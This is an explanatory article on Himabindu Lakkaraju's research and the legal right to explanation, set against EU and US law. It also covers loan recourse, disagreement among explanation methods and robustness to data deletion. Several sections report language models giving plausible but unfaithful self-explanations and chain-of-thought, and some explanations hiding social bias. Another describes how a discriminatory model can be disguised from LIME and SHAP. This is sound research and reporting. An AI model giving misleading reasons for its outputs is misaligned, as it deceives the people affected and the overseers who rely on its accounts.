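# Himabindu Lakkaraju on AI regulation and the right to explanation

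## What explanations do the laws promise, and why does Lakkaraju say research cannot yet supply them?

Himabindu Lakkaraju is a computer scientist at Harvard who studies how people can understand and check the output of machine-learning models, programs that learn their rules from data. In 2020 she co-founded the Trustworthy ML Initiative, a community for researchers in this field. In 2023 she became a fellow of AI2050, a research programme of the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, for work on whether the explanations large language models produce can meet regulators' standards.

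Much of that work concerns the right to explanation, a person's legal claim to learn why an automated system decided as it did. Lawyers disagree about how far any law grants this right. Lakkaraju instead objects that lawmakers have promised more than researchers can currently deliver.

### A refused loan

Suppose a bank's software refuses a loan to someone who earns €30,000 a year and missed a payment last winter. The software might be a short decision tree that first checks whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past twelve months and, if so, refuses the loan if they earn less than €40,000. Researchers call such a model inherently interpretable because anyone can read the reason for a decision off the tree.

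The bank might instead use a model that combines hundreds of inputs through millions of learned numbers. Nobody can tell from those numbers why the model made a particular decision, so the bank needs a post hoc explanation. To produce one, a separate method probes the finished model, often by changing the inputs slightly and recording how the output changes. The result is a simplified and usually approximate account of the model.

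One common form of explanation is feature importance, a score for how much each input contributed to the decision (say 0.5 for the missed payment, 0.3 for income, and the rest spread over the other inputs). Another is recourse, also called a counterfactual explanation, which states what the applicant would have to change to get a different answer. With the decision tree, recourse is easy to find. The applicant could earn €40,000 or apply again once the missed payment is more than a year old. With a complex model f and an applicant's data x, a program has to search for the nearest alternative x′ for which f(x′) is an approval. The distance between x and x′ is called the cost of the recourse. The recourse is valid if making the change produces the approval.

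Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computed. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. Any loan officer would find "income too low" plausible, but if no increase in the income figure changes the model's output, income was not the reason. Post hoc tools also give conflicting explanations. A 2023 TIME article on explainable AI gave the example of a loan refusal that one tool might attribute to the applicant's credit rating while another emphasises income. An applicant who is given one explanation has no way of knowing that the other exists.

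### What the legal texts promise

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law of 2016, is the oldest of the three texts. The Court of Justice's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) reproduces the disputed provisions in its opening pages. Articles 13 and 14 require a controller, the organisation responsible for processing someone's data, to tell people when it uses automated decision-making and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the expected consequences. Article 15 lets a person ask for that information.

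Article 22 gives a person the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions when a contract requires the decision, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented to it. If the exception is based on a contract or consent, the controller must at least let the person give their own view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

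None of those articles contains the phrase "right to explanation". The closest wording is in Recital 71, part of the preamble, which lists among its safeguards a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached after such assessment". Recitals help judges interpret a regulation but are not binding on their own. Article 17, the right to be forgotten, covers the erasure of personal data and does not mention explanation, though deleting data can invalidate an explanation that a company has already given.

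The EU's AI Act of 2024 is more direct. Article 86, "Right to explanation of individual decision-making", as given on the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86* page, covers decisions that an organisation bases on output from a high-risk system listed in the Act's Annex III. The affected person can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right can cover loan decisions, since software that evaluates people's creditworthiness counts as high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) notes for the leasing industry. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right.

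The corresponding US text is the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights* (2022). Its "notice and explanation" principle, the most generous of the three, states that people should know how and why a system reached an outcome that affects them, even when the system was only one input among several. Explanations should be "technically valid, meaningful and useful" to both the person affected and the system's operators, and their depth should match the risk. A disclaimer states that the document is non-binding, is not US government policy and creates no legal right.

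In the undated interview that forms AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Lakkaraju says that all these frameworks mention the right to explanation "in some form", and that they convey a right to know why whenever an automated system affects someone. This is a fair description of their spirit but too broad as a statement of law. The GDPR provisions apply only to decisions that are solely automated and have serious effects, Article 86 applies only to a closed list of uses, and the Blueprint is not legally binding.

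### The dispute over the GDPR, and how the Court settled it

In 2016 Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued that the GDPR would in effect create a right to explanation. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied in 2017 that the GDPR contains no such right. The legislature had put the word "explanation" in a recital but not in Article 22, and on their reading the binding articles promised only general information about how a system works.

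Sceptics argue partly from the shared wording of Articles 13, 14 and 15. A company issues the notices required by Articles 13 and 14 before it has decided anything, so they can hardly explain the decision, and sceptics conclude that Article 15 must also require only an abstract description. The legal scholar Tristan Radtke rejects this in *Right to explanation*, because a request for access would then add nothing to the notice the person had already received. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles argued in 2017 that information is "meaningful" if it lets people use their other rights. A 2024 commentary from the research programme AlgoSoc found much the same reading in the Advocate General's advice to the Court of Justice in the case that decided the matter.

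That case began when a mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, identified in the judgment as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. An automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet had found her creditworthiness insufficient. When CK asked how it had reached that result, the company told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also gave her a score, but according to the Advocate General's opinion for the Court of Justice, the Austrian court observed that CK had received a particularly high credit rating while her actual profile showed no creditworthiness at all.

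An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had broken Article 15. The city authority in Vienna then declined to enforce the ruling, saying the company had already told CK enough. She appealed, and a second court appointed an expert to work out what she should receive. The expert said the company should disclose the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to CK on each factor, and the intervals within which different data earned the same value. To let her check this information, the company should also supply the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

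The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that the controller must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used, and how (press release, *Automated credit assessment*, 2025). Handing over an algorithm does not meet that standard, because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible. It "could in particular be appropriate" to tell the person to what extent different data would have changed the result. If the controller claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give the disputed material to the supervisory authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests.

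Radtke considers it settled for now that the GDPR contains a right to explanation of individual decisions. Because of the word "actually" in the ruling, an account that sounds right but does not match the computation fails the Court's test. The Court has in effect made faithfulness a legal requirement, and Lakkaraju says current tools cannot guarantee faithfulness for complex models.

### The position in December 2026

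The AI Act's general date of application was 2 August 2026. A week earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force. It postponed Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which contain the classification rules and the main duties for high-risk systems. For systems on the Annex III list, those sections now apply from 2 December 2027. The right to explanation is in Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, and the Omnibus changed neither its wording nor its date. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) also shows the general date unchanged. On the plain text, the right has therefore applied since August 2026.

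It is less clear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. It covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify a system as high-risk do not apply to the Annex III list until December 2027. A bank could argue that until then it has no high-risk system to explain. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to Annex III, and that legislators postponed three sections by name and would have named Article 86 too if they had meant to postpone it. The applicant's argument seems stronger, but the amending regulation does not settle the question.

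The Act also leaves a gap for older software. Under the amended Article 111(2), it applies to operators of high-risk systems already on the market before the Chapter III date only if the design later changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private bank that does not change its current scoring model might therefore have no duty to explain its decisions under Article 86, even in 2028. The GDPR right would still apply if the decision was solely automated.

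For now, this makes the GDPR the more dependable of the two laws. BEUC's *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation, also interprets the laws to mean that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR right does. BEUC wants official guidelines on Article 86 and warns that without them the right could become a formality.

The Blueprint is now online in the archive of the Biden White House. Donald Trump revoked Joe Biden's main executive order on AI when he returned to office in January 2025. The Blueprint had never imposed a duty on anyone, so Americans who were refused loans lost no legal right when the administration changed.

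### Reasons are not recourse

All three texts promise reasons. None promises instructions for getting a different answer, and the two can come apart in either direction.

The expert in CK's case listed date of birth, address and sex among the data behind a score. If CK had learned that the same file with a different date of birth would have passed, she would have had a counterfactual of the kind the Court suggested. It might have given her grounds to complain of age discrimination, but it wouldn't have helped her get approved, because she can't change her date of birth. If the bank tells the applicant with the missed payment only that €10,000 more in income would secure the loan, that may be valid recourse, but it leaves out the missed payment, which could be a clerical error that one phone call would fix.

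BEUC and machine-learning researchers both ask for "actionable" explanations, so their demands are easy to confuse. BEUC means information that can support a complaint, while the researchers usually mean a change that the applicant can make. In a 2023 paper on explanation and deletion, Satyapriya Krishna, Jiaqi Ma and Lakkaraju describe the right to explanation as a right to an actionable explanation and study it through recourse. The Court's remark about varying the data gives that approach some legal support, but the Court said only that this "could be appropriate", not that it was required, and its purpose was to help people understand and challenge a decision. A technical result about recourse therefore bears on one possible way of satisfying the law, but not necessarily on the law itself.

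### Lakkaraju's case for explanation

In the AI2050 interview, Lakkaraju argues that high-stakes decisions stay with people because someone has to be accountable for them. When a treatment goes wrong, a doctor or hospital has to answer for it, and with full automation nobody would. But a doctor or loan officer who sees only a prediction cannot judge whether to follow it. They need the factors behind it, and "only then can they decide if they agree with a tool".

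This is a good argument for giving reasons to the professional. The European rights described above belong to the person affected by the decision, and the GDPR's version applies where no professional took part in it. The Blueprint mentions both audiences. The AI Act's duties on human oversight and on information for the organisations that use a system come closest to Lakkaraju's concern, but the EU has just postponed the sections containing them to December 2027.

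The interviewer told her that some readers of the *Wall Street Journal* had objected to any requirement to disclose the use of AI, partly because people often get no explanation of decisions that humans make about them. Lakkaraju replies that this varies with the setting. College admissions are fairly opaque, but a patient who sues over a failed procedure sets off a detailed inquiry. She wants explanations only where the stakes call for them. She adds that one bad decision-maker can do only so much damage, while an automated tool may repeat the same mistake across a state or a country.

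Lakkaraju's point about settings holds up well, and lending is a better example than the ones she chose. US law has for decades required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons, whether a clerk or a computer made the decision. Her point about scale proves less than it seems to. A fault that runs through a million decisions is a strong reason to audit the system by comparing outcomes across groups, but a weaker reason to send a million people individual explanations, because such a pattern is mostly invisible in a single case.

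The other objection was that the quality of a decision matters more than the reasoning behind it. Lakkaraju answers that these tools will never be right every time, and that explanations are useful when a tool is wrong and a human should step in. That depends on explanations helping people spot errors, and the evidence is not encouraging. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI recommendation whether or not it was correct. Lakkaraju reports from her own experience that doctors tend to find a language model's explanation convincing, even when changing the features it names doesn't change the output. Her reply therefore works for faithful explanations, but explanations that are merely plausible could make people less likely to catch errors.

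CK's case is a better answer to the objection that accuracy is what counts, because people who hold this view still need some way to check accuracy. Nobody outside Dun & Bradstreet could tell whether her score was accurate, and what the company had told her contradicted her actual profile.

Lakkaraju says the tools lag behind the rules partly because models have grown over the past decade to billions of learned parameters, and partly because developers train language models on human preferences, which rewards answers that people like. She also says academics get more credit for another machine-learning paper than for meeting policymakers. Model size need not be an obstacle for loans, because no law obliges a bank to use a model with billions of parameters. A bank that scored applicants with a short decision tree could explain every refusal exactly, but research cannot yet supply a dependable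 explanation of whatever model a company prefers.

### Schumer's proposal and the replies to it

The same disagreement arose in Washington in June 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, presented a framework for AI legislation. TIME reported that explainability was its closest part to a concrete proposal. Schumer wanted Americans to be able to ask why a system had chosen one answer over another, but conceded that this was among the "thorniest" technical problems in AI. Lakkaraju said policymakers believe researchers can do more than the technology yet allows. She noted that researchers had written hundreds of papers on explaining standard predictive models, but far fewer on large language models.

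Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University and a co-author of the Blueprint, drew a different conclusion from much the same facts. He argued that Congress should require systems to be explainable and let developers choose the method. "How that plays out will be a matter for innovation," he said. Five or six years of work had produced many techniques for explaining simpler systems, which gave him some reason for confidence. Sara Hooker, who led the research lab at the AI company Cohere, saw no such reason with the largest systems. She said attempts to interpret them were like reading tea leaves and "often no better than random". She expected a general mandate either to stifle innovation or, like the GDPR, to go unenforced in practice.

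Venkatasubramanian's approach sets a standard and leaves the method open, much as the Court of Justice later did. It works if regulators can tell a faithful explanation from a plausible one. Otherwise, developers will develop whatever explanations satisfy the reader. Hooker's remark about the GDPR has only partly held up. The Court has since shown that the right to explanation has content and that trade secrecy does not automatically defeat it. But CK had won her case in Austria in October 2019, and judges were still working out what the company had to tell her in February 2025.

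## Can an explanation satisfy the rule and still mislead?

A bank that owes an applicant an explanation normally chooses the method, runs it and sends the result. The European texts describe what the explanation must achieve but leave the method to the bank. With a complex model, an explanation can therefore fit the wording of the law and still mislead the applicant, even if nobody at the bank intends it.

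### Why a close match is not enough

Researchers often judge a post hoc explanation by its fidelity. They treat the explanation as a small model and count how often it gives the same answer as the complex one. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, points out that an explanation wholly faithful to the model would be the model, so the original would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong about one decision in ten, and a loan applicant can't tell whether their own decision is among those it gets wrong.

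An explanation can mislead even if it agrees with the model on every decision. Suppose everyone in a bank's records who earns under €40,000 rents their home, and everyone else owns theirs. If a model refuses all renters, an explanation based only on income would match its decision on every applicant but give the wrong reason each time. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) prove the general point in *How do I fool you?* using two perfectly correlated inputs.

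The error can also make a model look worse than it is. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model, with race as one of its inputs, to the scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending. ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race and could produce the same pattern even if COMPAS does not use race.

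Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) note in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* that, for the models people most need explained, there is usually no true list of the inputs that mattered to check an explanation against. Sara Hooker and colleagues instead test an explanation by retraining the model with and without the supposedly important inputs, but a refused applicant has no access to the model.

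Someone can also exploit this gap on purpose. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019), which Lakkaraju co-wrote, showed how to make a discriminatory model look harmless when it is explained with LIME or SHAP, two of the most popular methods for scoring feature importance.

### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Osbert Bastani tested how misleading explanations affect the people who read them. They recruited 47 law students who knew at least something about bail decisions, in which a US judge decides whether to release a defendant before trial. The students marked which of 37 facts about defendants a model should use and which it should leave out. They most often excluded race and gender, and most often included previous jail terms and past failures to appear in court.

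The model in the study instead used race and gender and ignored both of the wanted factors. It was short enough to read, so the researchers could show the model itself to some students and only an explanation to others. In the main study, 41 students each saw one version, chosen at random, and answered yes or no to whether they would trust the underlying model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Agreement with the model | Students who would trust it |
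|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 100% | 9.1% |
| An explanation with race, gender and both wanted factors | 98.9% | 10% |
| An explanation with none of those four factors | 97.3% | 70% |
| An explanation with both wanted factors, but not race or gender | 98.2% | 88% |

Trust rose nearly tenfold between the first row and the last, although the model was the same. The explanations matched the model about equally well, so fidelity can't account for the difference. The researchers had warned everyone that the explanations showed correlations, not causes. When the researchers asked for reasons, the students mostly mentioned whether race and gender appeared in the explanations.

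The groups had only about ten students each. The 9.1% figure is consistent with one student in eleven saying yes, and if one more in that group had done so, the multiple would have halved. The gap is still too wide to be due to chance. A bigger limitation is that these explanations described the whole model, whereas the right to explanation concerns a single decision. The study is therefore most relevant to an official or a court deciding whether to approve a system.

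The other six students could explore several explanations and ask, for example, how the model treated defendants of different races. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few to show that this approach solves the problem, but the result suggests that readers do better when they choose the questions.

### When the methods disagree

Krishna and colleagues, with Lakkaraju as senior author, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method to explain a prediction, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. One interviewee recalled a loan refusal in which one method indicated that a bankruptcy had contributed to the refusal and another indicated that it had favoured approval.

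The researchers turned these complaints into six measures. The simplest, feature agreement, takes the k most important inputs from explanations A and B and calculates the share they have in common:

feature agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k

Three stricter versions count a shared input only if its rank, its direction of effect, or both also match. The last two measures compare how the explanations order a set of inputs chosen by the user. Suppose one explanation of a refused loan lists the missed payment, income and postcode, in that order, and another lists income, the missed payment and age. Their feature agreement is 2/3, but their rank agreement is zero.

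The team applied six explanation methods to models trained on four datasets. One dataset held seven facts about each of 4,937 defendants whom COMPAS had scored. For a neural network trained on it, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the inputs in partly reversed order (a negative correlation) for some defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but that measure overstates how well the methods agree here. Any two sets of five inputs drawn from seven must share at least three, so the score can't fall below 0.6.

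Disagreement was stronger on a German dataset of 1,000 loan applicants with twenty inputs each, and stronger still on news articles, where most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top words. On images, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely when they worked with large regions of a picture, scoring between 0.82 and 0.95 on all six measures, but two other methods that worked pixel by pixel had a rank correlation of only 0.001.

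In a separate study, 25 researchers and practitioners compared pairs of explanations and said which they would rely on. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was, and another third concerned which explanation better matched their intuition. Fourteen participants said they met such disagreements in their own work. Seven of them had a personal rule of thumb, five had no way to decide ("no clear answer to me", one wrote), and two tried to measure fidelity. The paper's headline figure, that 86% used arbitrary rules or did not know what to do, refers to 12 of these 14 people.

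Two explanation methods can disagree and both be correct, because they may measure different things. Some measure how the output responds to a tiny change in an input, while others measure how far the input moves the output from a baseline. If an applicant earns far too little, another €100 would not change the decision, yet low income may still account for most of the refusal.

This makes a selective explanation easy to defend. A bank might run six explanation methods on a refused application and find that four rank the applicant's postcode, which may stand in for ethnicity, as the most important factor, while two rank income first. If the bank sends the applicant an explanation based on income, it has invented nothing and used a recognised method. The GDPR, the AI Act and the Blueprint neither specify a method nor call for the bank to report the other results. The Court of Justice's requirement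 to explain the procedure "actually applied" would rule out a fabricated explanation, but challenging a selective one would require showing which ranking was right, and there is usually no true ranking to compare it with. Discrimination law might still apply to the decision itself, but the explanation would give the applicant no reason to invoke it.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more often, with an adjustable setting for how much they disagree. That would leave a company fewer explanations to choose from. But the company would control the setting, and two methods can agree even when both are unfaithful to the model.

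### Language models that explain themselves

A company that uses a large language model can ask the model for its reasons, so it doesn't need a separate explanation method. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, argue that these self-explanations are plausible by default. Models learn from human writing and human ratings, and neither is a check on whether the stated reasons match the model's computation.

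Their paper is a review and an argument, and its main medical example is hypothetical. In that example, a model predicts epilepsy, and its explanation lists white blood cell count and serotonin levels. The physician finds this sensible and accepts the prediction, but the prediction depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. The paper also includes a real exchange about whether "David Silva took a throw in" is a plausible sentence. The model answered that it was, since throw-ins are common in football. After the experimenters swapped the order of the two answer options, it answered that the sentence was implausible because midfielders don't usually take throws. Neither explanation mentioned the order of the options.

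In her AI2050 interview, Lakkaraju describes doctors who were persuaded by a model's explanation even though the reasons it gave did not drive the output. She calls such models "deceptively explainable". Her account is an anecdote without numbers, but anyone with access to a model can check for the same problem by changing the features the explanation names and seeing whether the output changes. A patient or applicant who receives only a letter can't run that check.

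Faithfulness matters less in other settings. A student who asks for the value of 5! wants to see 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, regardless of how the model arrived at 120.

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tried to measure the problem in chain-of-thought reasoning, the steps a model writes out before its answer. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, they altered those steps, for instance by inserting mistakes, and checked whether the answer changed. If it didn't, the model probably wasn't relying on the steps. Larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks.

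In *On the Hardness of Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), Ley, Tanneru, Lakkaraju and colleagues tried to make models' written reasoning more faithful by putting examples of faithful reasoning in the prompt, training models further on such examples, and adjusting the models' internal signals directly. The first two methods brought slight gains that did not carry over between datasets, and the third did almost nothing. To score each piece of reasoning, they fed it back to the model one step at a time and checked whether the model moved towards its final answer as the steps accumulated. The test is imperfect because a model that can produce the value of 5! without intermediate steps scores badly even if every written step is correct. A high score also shows only that the text influenced the answer, not that it included every influence.

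These tests used older models such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, so the exact figures may not hold today, but researchers still find unfaithful explanations. Of the later studies, *Walk the Talk?* (Matton, 2025) comes closest to measuring the problem in the story about the doctors. Its method uses a second language model to change particular concepts in each question, estimates how much each concept affects the answer, and compares the result with the concepts that the explanation implies were important. Some explanations hid the influence of social bias. On medical questions, some were misleading about which evidence had affected the answer.

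Other studies are more encouraging. In *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), plausibility and faithfulness rose together, and larger models tended to do better on both, though the sample was small and another language model judged plausibility. *LExT* (2025) reports a similar pattern on medical questions, where Llama and Gemma models did well on both measures and Phi 3.5 and Meditron did poorly on both. This counts against Agarwal and colleagues' worry that making explanations more plausible may make them less faithful. But these studies compare models, while the right to explanation concerns individual cases. A model that does well on average can still give a patient a persuasive false reason.

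The studies also conflict on whether larger models are more faithful, partly because they measure different things. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, attributes such conflicts to researchers' inability to observe a model's reasoning directly. They rely instead on proxies with different assumptions, and the thesis treats validating faithfulness as an unsolved problem. A regulator who took Venkatasubramanian's advice and let developers choose the method would therefore have no agreed way to test what they submitted.

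### Rudin's answer: use a model people can read

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks companies should use inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining black boxes. She calls it a myth that simple models are less accurate on data that fits in a spreadsheet. On records from Broward County, Florida, a model with three rules was about as accurate as COMPAS, which takes more than 130 factors. The three rules predict an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three.

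Rudin describes a similar case in lending in *Transparency, Explainability, Intellectual Property, & Copyright*, a later statement to the US Senate. In a 2018 competition to predict loan defaults, the organisers, who included the credit-scoring company FICO, didn't think an interpretable model could be accurate enough, so they told entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Newer algorithms have matched deep learning on the same data with models that fit on an index card.

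Rudin's proposed rule would ban black boxes from decisions that seriously affect a person, except where nobody can build an interpretable model that is just as accurate. It would cover bail, parole, home loans and many healthcare decisions, with possible exceptions where a model is always right or people can easily check its output. A weaker version from the 2018 paper would only require organisations to report how accurate interpretable methods were on the same task.

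Where the strong rule applied, a company could not choose among explanations, because the model would be its own explanation. In 2018 Rudin found it unclear whether the GDPR required explanations to be faithful. The Court of Justice has since asked for the procedure actually applied, which a bank with a readable model can supply. The bail study also supports Rudin, since nearly everyone who saw the model itself rejected it. Short models also allow fewer clerical errors. If staff mistype 1% of entries, more than half of all 130-item forms will contain a mistake.

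The rule would not deal with inputs that stand in for race. A reader who looked only for the word "race" could miss the problem in a readable model that used postcodes, much as readers in the bail study did when the explanations left race out. It is also hard to prove that no equally accurate interpretable model exists, and a company that profits from secrecy has little reason to search hard for one. Rudin concedes that building interpretable models can take a lot of expertise and computing power. She has developed interpretable networks for images, but according to the Senate statement, language generation benefits from very complex models, so the rule offers little to the doctors in Lakkaraju's story.

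### Letting the regulator choose the explanation

Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, defend complex models on different grounds. They cite Lakkaraju's work on the limits of post hoc explanations and reply that an explanation's value depends on what someone wants to find out. In their model, a regulator sees only a short summary of a lender's algorithm, a linear regression of its scores on a few variables. A regulator worried about racial gaps should choose the variables that best predict who belongs to a minority, even if other variables better predict who will repay.

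They tested this on about 300,000 US credit files with 518 variables each. A simulated lender approved everyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying, which made non-minority applicants 4.5 percentage points more likely to get credit. The simulated regulator then required a five-variable summary of the lender's model to match values it had set. The gap fell to 0.9 points when the variables were chosen to describe the model in general, and to about zero, with a small loss of accuracy, when they were chosen to expose group differences. Forcing the lender to use a simple five-variable model narrowed the gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

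The paper also gives a condition for when this works. Call the lender's preferred scoring model L and the regulator's R. Allowing a complex model and checking its summary beats requiring a simple model when

error in summarising (L − R) < error in summarising R,

where both summaries use only a few variables. In other words, the difference between what the two sides want has to be easier to describe than the regulator's ideal model. If their aims differ in large or intricate ways, the simple model can win.

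These results don't test Rudin's claim about lending, though they seem to contradict it. The simple model was a linear regression on five variables, while Rudin has in mind rule lists and point systems that algorithms optimise for accuracy. Rudin's rule would also allow the lender's complex model if nobody could build an interpretable one to match it.

Under Blattner and colleagues' proposal, the company does not choose the explanation, so a bank cannot pick a favorable one to show regulators. The regulator still has to know what to look for, since a summary designed to reveal a racial gap may miss one that affects disabled applicants. It also needs the model the lender actually uses and a way to identify which group each applicant belongs to, which the researchers inferred from names and addresses. An applicant might face a fairer model, but could not learn why the bank refused their loan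 from five coefficients fitted across a whole loan book.

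## Can a company honour both the right to explanation and the right to be forgotten?

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan in January and tells her that its model would approve her if she earned $5,000 more. She takes on extra work. In March a few other customers use their right to be forgotten, so the bank deletes their records and retrains the model on the rest. In June she applies again with the higher income, and the new model refuses her.

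Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Towards Bridging the Gaps*, use a similar example and say that the bank has violated the applicant's right to explanation. That follows if the right is a right to recourse, as they assume, but the law does not clearly grant one. The bank's account of the January decision is still true in June, and the GDPR does not turn recourse into a promise about later decisions. But the applicant has spent months following advice that no longer works. A bank can prevent this fairly easily with a simple model, though it is much harder with a neural network.

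### How few deletions it takes

Pawelczyk, Biega and colleagues (2022) were the first to study the problem, in *On the Trade-Off between Actionable Explanations and the Right to be Forgotten*, which Lakkaraju did not work on. They trained models on records of 21,790 US law students and on Heloc, a dataset about home-equity borrowers. They treated anyone with a below-median score as refused and calculated recourse for each one. They then used a program to search for the most damaging deletions. It removed each training record in turn, updated the model, counted how many recourses stopped working, and kept the worst deletion. It then looked for the record that did the most harm in combination with the first, and so on up to 14 records.

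According to the abstract, deleting as few as two records can invalidate up to 95% of recourses. The results section gives higher figures: five deletions for linear models and roughly nine for an approximation of very wide neural networks. All of these are small numbers of deletions out of thousands of records.

So few deletions can do so much because ordinary recourse asks for the smallest change that works, which leaves every applicant right at the edge of approval. If the approval line moves slightly the wrong way, nearly all of them end up on the wrong side together. For linear regression, the shift in the model's parameters w after deleting record i is

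w − w₋ᵢ = (XᵀX)⁻¹xᵢ · rᵢ / (1 − hᵢᵢ)

where X is the table of training inputs, rᵢ is the model's error on record i, and hᵢᵢ measures how unusual that record is. Unusual records that the model fits badly therefore move it most.

Random deletions did far less damage. Customers who leave a bank don't coordinate to invalidate other people's advice, so the 95% figure is a worst case rather than a forecast. Removing the 15 most damaging records before training didn't fix the problem, because it reduced invalidation by at most six percentage points.

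### Advice with a safety margin

Krishna, Ma and Lakkaraju's method, ROCERF (Robust Counterfactual Explanations under the Right to be Forgotten), asks the applicant for slightly more than the minimum. It starts from a model that gives each applicant a score f(x) and approves them if the score is at least zero. For an applicant with data x₀, ordinary recourse is the nearest x that passes:

minimise ‖x − x₀‖ subject to f(x) ≥ 0

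ROCERF also requires x to pass under every model the bank could have after deleting any k of its n training records. Checking this directly would mean retraining the model once for each possible set of deletions, which is more than eight trillion times for five deletions from 1,000 records.

The method instead estimates each record's influence on the score at x:

aᵢ(x) = β(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the pull of record i on the model's parameters, H describes how firmly the training data as a whole hold those parameters in place, and β(x) is how strongly the score at x responds to each parameter. Deleting record i changes the score by about aᵢ(x)/n. This is a first-order estimate, which treats small effects as straight lines, so the effects of several deletions simply add up. The worst set of k deletions is then the k records with the lowest influences, and one condition replaces the trillions:

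f(x) + (1/n) × (sum of the k lowest aᵢ(x)) ≥ m

The margin m allows for errors in the estimate. A program searches for the nearest x that meets this condition.

As an invented example, suppose the score is 0.5x − 3, where x is income in units of $10,000. Ordinary recourse is x = 6, or $60,000. The bank has 1,000 records and wants its advice to stay valid after any five deletions. The five most harmful influences add up to −40, which is −0.04 when divided by 1,000. With m = 0, the condition becomes 0.5x − 3.04 ≥ 0, so x = 6.08 and the bank should tell the applicant to aim for $60,800. This example is simplified because it holds the influences fixed. They actually change with x, and the real program recalculates them for each candidate value.

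The researchers proved a guarantee for regularised logistic regression, a linear model with a penalty that keeps its parameters small. If m is large enough and a solution exists, the advice survives any k deletions, and

extra cost ≤ kC / (n‖θ‖)

where θ stands for the model's parameters and C is a constant that does not depend on n. If the bank in the example had 100,000 records and the same five worst influences, the extra income would fall from $800 to $8.

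A bank's size probably doesn't lower the extra cost, because a bank with a hundred times as many customers would receive about a hundred times as many deletion requests, leaving k/n the same. The extra cost stays low because only a small share of customers ask for deletion.

### What the tests found

The researchers tested ROCERF on three datasets: German Credit (1,000 bank customers), Adult (income and employment data on 48,842 people) and COMPAS (18,876 defendants). They deleted between 0.5% and 5% of the training records at random, retrained the model and checked how many recourses still worked, repeating this 100 times. Although ROCERF prepared for deletions of only 0.5%, its recourses for logistic regression stayed 100% valid in almost every setting.

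They compared it with three other methods. SCFE searches for the nearest change, C-CHVAE searches for realistic ones, and ROAR, which Lakkaraju co-wrote in 2021, guards against small changes in the model's parameters. All three lost a lot of validity on at least some of the logistic regression tests. The table gives the average cost of each method's recourse. These costs are best compared only within a column.

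| Method | German Credit, logistic | COMPAS, logistic | Adult, logistic | German Credit, neural | COMPAS, neural | Adult, neural |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCFE | 0.82 | 0.78 | 1.04 | 1.18 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| C-CHVAE | 8.51 | 5.93 | 3.79 | 4.45 | 5.98 | 8.83 |
| ROAR | 1.45 | 1.08 | 1.07 | 3.84 | 1.09 | 4.07 |
| ROCERF | 1.35 | 0.87 | 1.14 | 2.76 | 3.07 | 4.06 |

With logistic regression, following ROCERF's advice took about 10% more effort than following SCFE's on Adult, 12% more on COMPAS and 65% more on German Credit. ROCERF allowed for the same share of deletions on all three datasets, so that can't explain the larger increase on German Credit. That dataset has 60 inputs for only 1,000 people, so it may determine the model's parameters less precisely.

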